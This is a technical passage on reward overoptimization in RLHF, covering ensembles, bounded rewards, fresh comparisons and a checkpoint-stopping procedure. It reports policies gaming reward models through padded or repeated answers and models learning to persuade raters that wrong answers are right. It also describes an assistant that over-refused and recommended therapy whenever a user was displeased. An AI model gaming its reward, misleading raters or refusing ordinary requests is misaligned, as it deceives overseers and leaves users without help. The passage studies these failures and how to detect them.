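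Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, are less optimistic. They trained reward models on human comparisons, varying the random seed in either pretraining or fine-tuning. The models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but disagreed more as PPO changed the policy. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles of models that shared pretraining, and both beat a single model. Neither kind of ensemble removed errors that all its members made. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, those trained for factual accuracy wrote ones that were too short, and assistants overused stock answer formats.

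Disagreement among five reward models trained with different random seeds can show where the preference data doesn't determine the reward, but it can't show a preference for length that all five learned from that data. Reward models built from different pretrained families should be more diverse than models that differ only in seed.

Eisenstein and colleagues also identify a problem with taking the minimum score across reward models. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so one model may score every response to a prompt 5 points higher than another does. The minimum then always comes from the lower-scoring model. To fix this, they add a small penalty proportional to (r_w + r_l)² to the loss, where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero.

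In the cost example, using five 7-billion-parameter reward models instead of one would take 56 GB more memory and 40% more operations per token. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to avoid this overhead, which remains even with low-rank adapters, by estimating uncertainty with a single existing reward model. For most teams, the simpler first step is to use one larger reward model during training and an ensemble only to check saved checkpoints.

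### Bounded rewards and the frozen value model

Another defence limits the reward from very high scores. If the policy receives σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is a typical score for the prompt, raising the score from r₀ to r₀ + 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from r₀ + 4 to r₀ + 5 adds 0.01. Bounding the reward of each response also rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but according to Kwa and colleagues, bounding only the batch average does not. Once the average is near its ceiling, the policy gains more by lowering its KL divergence, and a few extreme responses let it do that without losing reward.

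*Unlocking the Critic* tested a much stricter bound on math problems in September 2026. It first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO, during which the value model learned to predict whether answers would be correct. It then froze the value model and used its score for each response as the only reward. Longer responses got lower scores, even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, so some runs subtracted a correction for this length bias. A binary version gave a reward of 1 if the corrected score was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Results are percentages on AIME 2026, where the starting policy got 21.2.

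| Reward | Best score | Final score | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers (ordinary PPO) | 25.0 | 21.7 | Little |
| Frozen value model, no length correction | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| Frozen value model, full length correction | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |
| Frozen value model, binary (average of three runs) | 25.7 | 21.2 | Within 13% |

The run with the full correction at first did better than training on the true answers, but then lost more than it had gained. By the end, 97% of its responses hit the token limit, and a typical response stated its answer 68 times, up from 1.8. The decline showed in accuracy on held-out problems, but not in entropy, which had barely changed, or in the value model's average score, which stayed close to the true success rate.

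The binary reward prevented the collapse because scoring further above the threshold added no reward. It kept training stable for more than 300 steps, but the final average equals the starting score, so stability didn't bring a lasting gain on this test. The 29.2 is also partly luck, since it is the best of many noisy evaluations. Correcting for this lowers it to 25.7 and the binary runs to between 21.4 and 22.7.

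The value model here learned from verified answers, not human preferences. With a learned reward, a hard threshold would also discard the small differences in quality that PPO needs to learn from, so a smooth bound is more natural to try.

### Fresh comparisons on current outputs

None of these defences gives the reward model new information about what people want. To provide it, developers have to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and run PPO again. Anthropic did this about once a week for five weeks, adding 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from its newest models to 96,000 earlier ones. The new comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model matched people's choices 74% of the time when the responses came from the original model, but only 67% of the time when they came from PPO-trained models.

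The improvement came partly from the source of the comparisons, not only from the extra data. Anthropic's paper reports a controlled test of two policies whose reward models had each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One set came entirely from the original model. The other was an equal mixture of comparisons from the original model, best-of-n sampling and PPO-trained models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

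Gao's formula gives a rough idea of what repetition can achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

k · R(d/k) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the illustrative case, one round to d = 4.5 gains 1.79, while two rounds of half that distance gain 3.04. The two-round figure is probably optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as good on its starting policy as the first was on the supervised model, but Anthropic's comparisons became harder with every improvement. The formula also can't hold for very small d, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero.

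*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated labelling effective but expensive and slow. PPO also makes responses less varied, so the new comparisons are less informative. Anthropic partly countered this by collecting comparisons from several checkpoints at once.

### A reward model that follows the policy

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updates the reward model during the run without new labels. The reward model takes the policy's last-layer hidden states for each response as input, along with the response itself. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model on one pair of responses per prompt, treating the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. A second loss term spreads out the scores of responses to the same prompt. Only the output layer and the part that processes the hidden states are trained, so the extra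 computation is small.

With RLOO, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 5.2 to 8.0 points and the length-adjusted win rate by 2.9 to 6.1. On Reddit summaries the gain was 6.3 points. These gains are useful, but RLOO uses a group baseline, so they don't show how R2M would perform with PPO and a value model. R2M also takes its training pairs from the reward model's own ranking. If the reward model overrates cheerful endings, training on those pairs reinforces the error. R2M may help the reward model adapt as the policy's writing changes, but it can't replace human comparisons where the original labels were wrong or missing.

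### Evidence from people

Most of the measurements above use a model as the judge. In Anthropic's paper, crowdworkers compared checkpoints from a run, so the reward model's predictions can be checked against their choices. They preferred the later checkpoints, but by less than the reward model's scores predicted, largely because the policy's responses had moved away from the reward model's training data.

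Earlier Anthropic policies were noticeably overoptimized. They gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. In a similar run, scores on harmful prompts reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while scores on ordinary requests were still well inside it. The policy was overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness, which a single average score would not show. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

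People can also be wrong about what they are judging. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Its reward models scored a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". Gao and colleagues mention an older experiment with human feedback in which a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can learn through RLHF to persuade raters that wrong answers are right.

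Raters' own mistakes are harder to catch than an exploited reward model. The reward model may predict the raters' preferences correctly, so win rates keep rising, and new comparisons repeat the same mistakes. The gold-model experiments can't reveal them either, because the gold score is correct by definition. Detecting them takes questions with known answers, or raters with enough time and expertise to check the responses.

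### When to stop

1. **Set up independent judges before training.** Reserve about 400 prompts, grouped by category, and include some whose answers can be checked. As a cheap alarm, split the comparisons in two, train one reward model on each half and use only one for PPO. In Anthropic's runs the two scores agreed at first and then separated as the policy exploited the one it trained on. By the estimate from OpenAI's summarization work, halving the data costs about one point of accuracy. The alarm can miss errors that both halves share, so a different base model for the second one is worth the trouble.

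2. **Save checkpoints at even steps of √KL**, for example at KL divergences of 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. Without a penalty, √KL grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so regular intervals achieve nearly the same thing.

3. **Compare each checkpoint with the supervised model** on the reserved prompts, using a judge that played no part in training. With 400 comparisons the margin of error is about 5 points, so a small drop may be noise. Look at each category and at response length as well as the average.

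4. **Stop when two checkpoints in a row fail to beat the best one so far**, or sooner if an important category clearly gets worse. Of the checkpoints within the margin of error of the best, take the earliest. The flat top of the curve means that this costs little, and the policy will have picked up fewer of the reward model's errors.

5. **Have people judge the last two or three candidates on new prompts.** The checkpoint that won the earlier comparison probably had some luck, like the 29.2 on AIME. Give the raters reference material and time to check facts.

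If quality peaks before the model is good enough, more PPO against the same reward model won't help. The candidates from the fifth step are a good source of responses for the next round of comparisons.

### Overoptimization or optimizer failure

Quality can fall because the optimizer is maximizing a flawed reward or because the optimizer has broken down. The reward model's score on the reserved prompts usually shows which has happened.

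| Reward-model score | Independent quality | Likely cause | Other signs | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training is working | Steady KL divergence | Continue to the next checkpoint |
| Rises | Falls | Overoptimization | Longer or more uniform responses; reward models disagree more | Return to the best checkpoint and improve the reward model |
| Falls | Falls | Optimizer failure | Jumps in KL divergence or gradient norm; a bad value model | Return to an earlier checkpoint; check the value model and learning rate |
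| Flat | Flat | Too little learning signal, or a penalty that is too strong | KL divergence hardly moves; scores differ little within a prompt | Check the spread of scores, then the KL coefficient |
| Rises on training prompts only | Falls | Overfitting to the training prompts | A growing gap between training and reserved prompts | Use more prompts or stop earlier |

Training reward can keep rising while validation accuracy collapses, even when the rewards are verifiable. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this in the late stages of training. Scores on held-out prompts then help distinguish overfitting from a flaw in the reward check.

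One of these failures can also lead to the other. An overoptimized policy may start producing text so unfamiliar to the value model that its predictions become inaccurate, and then the reward falls too. If independently measured quality in the log was already falling while the reward was still rising, a lower learning rate will only delay the same result.
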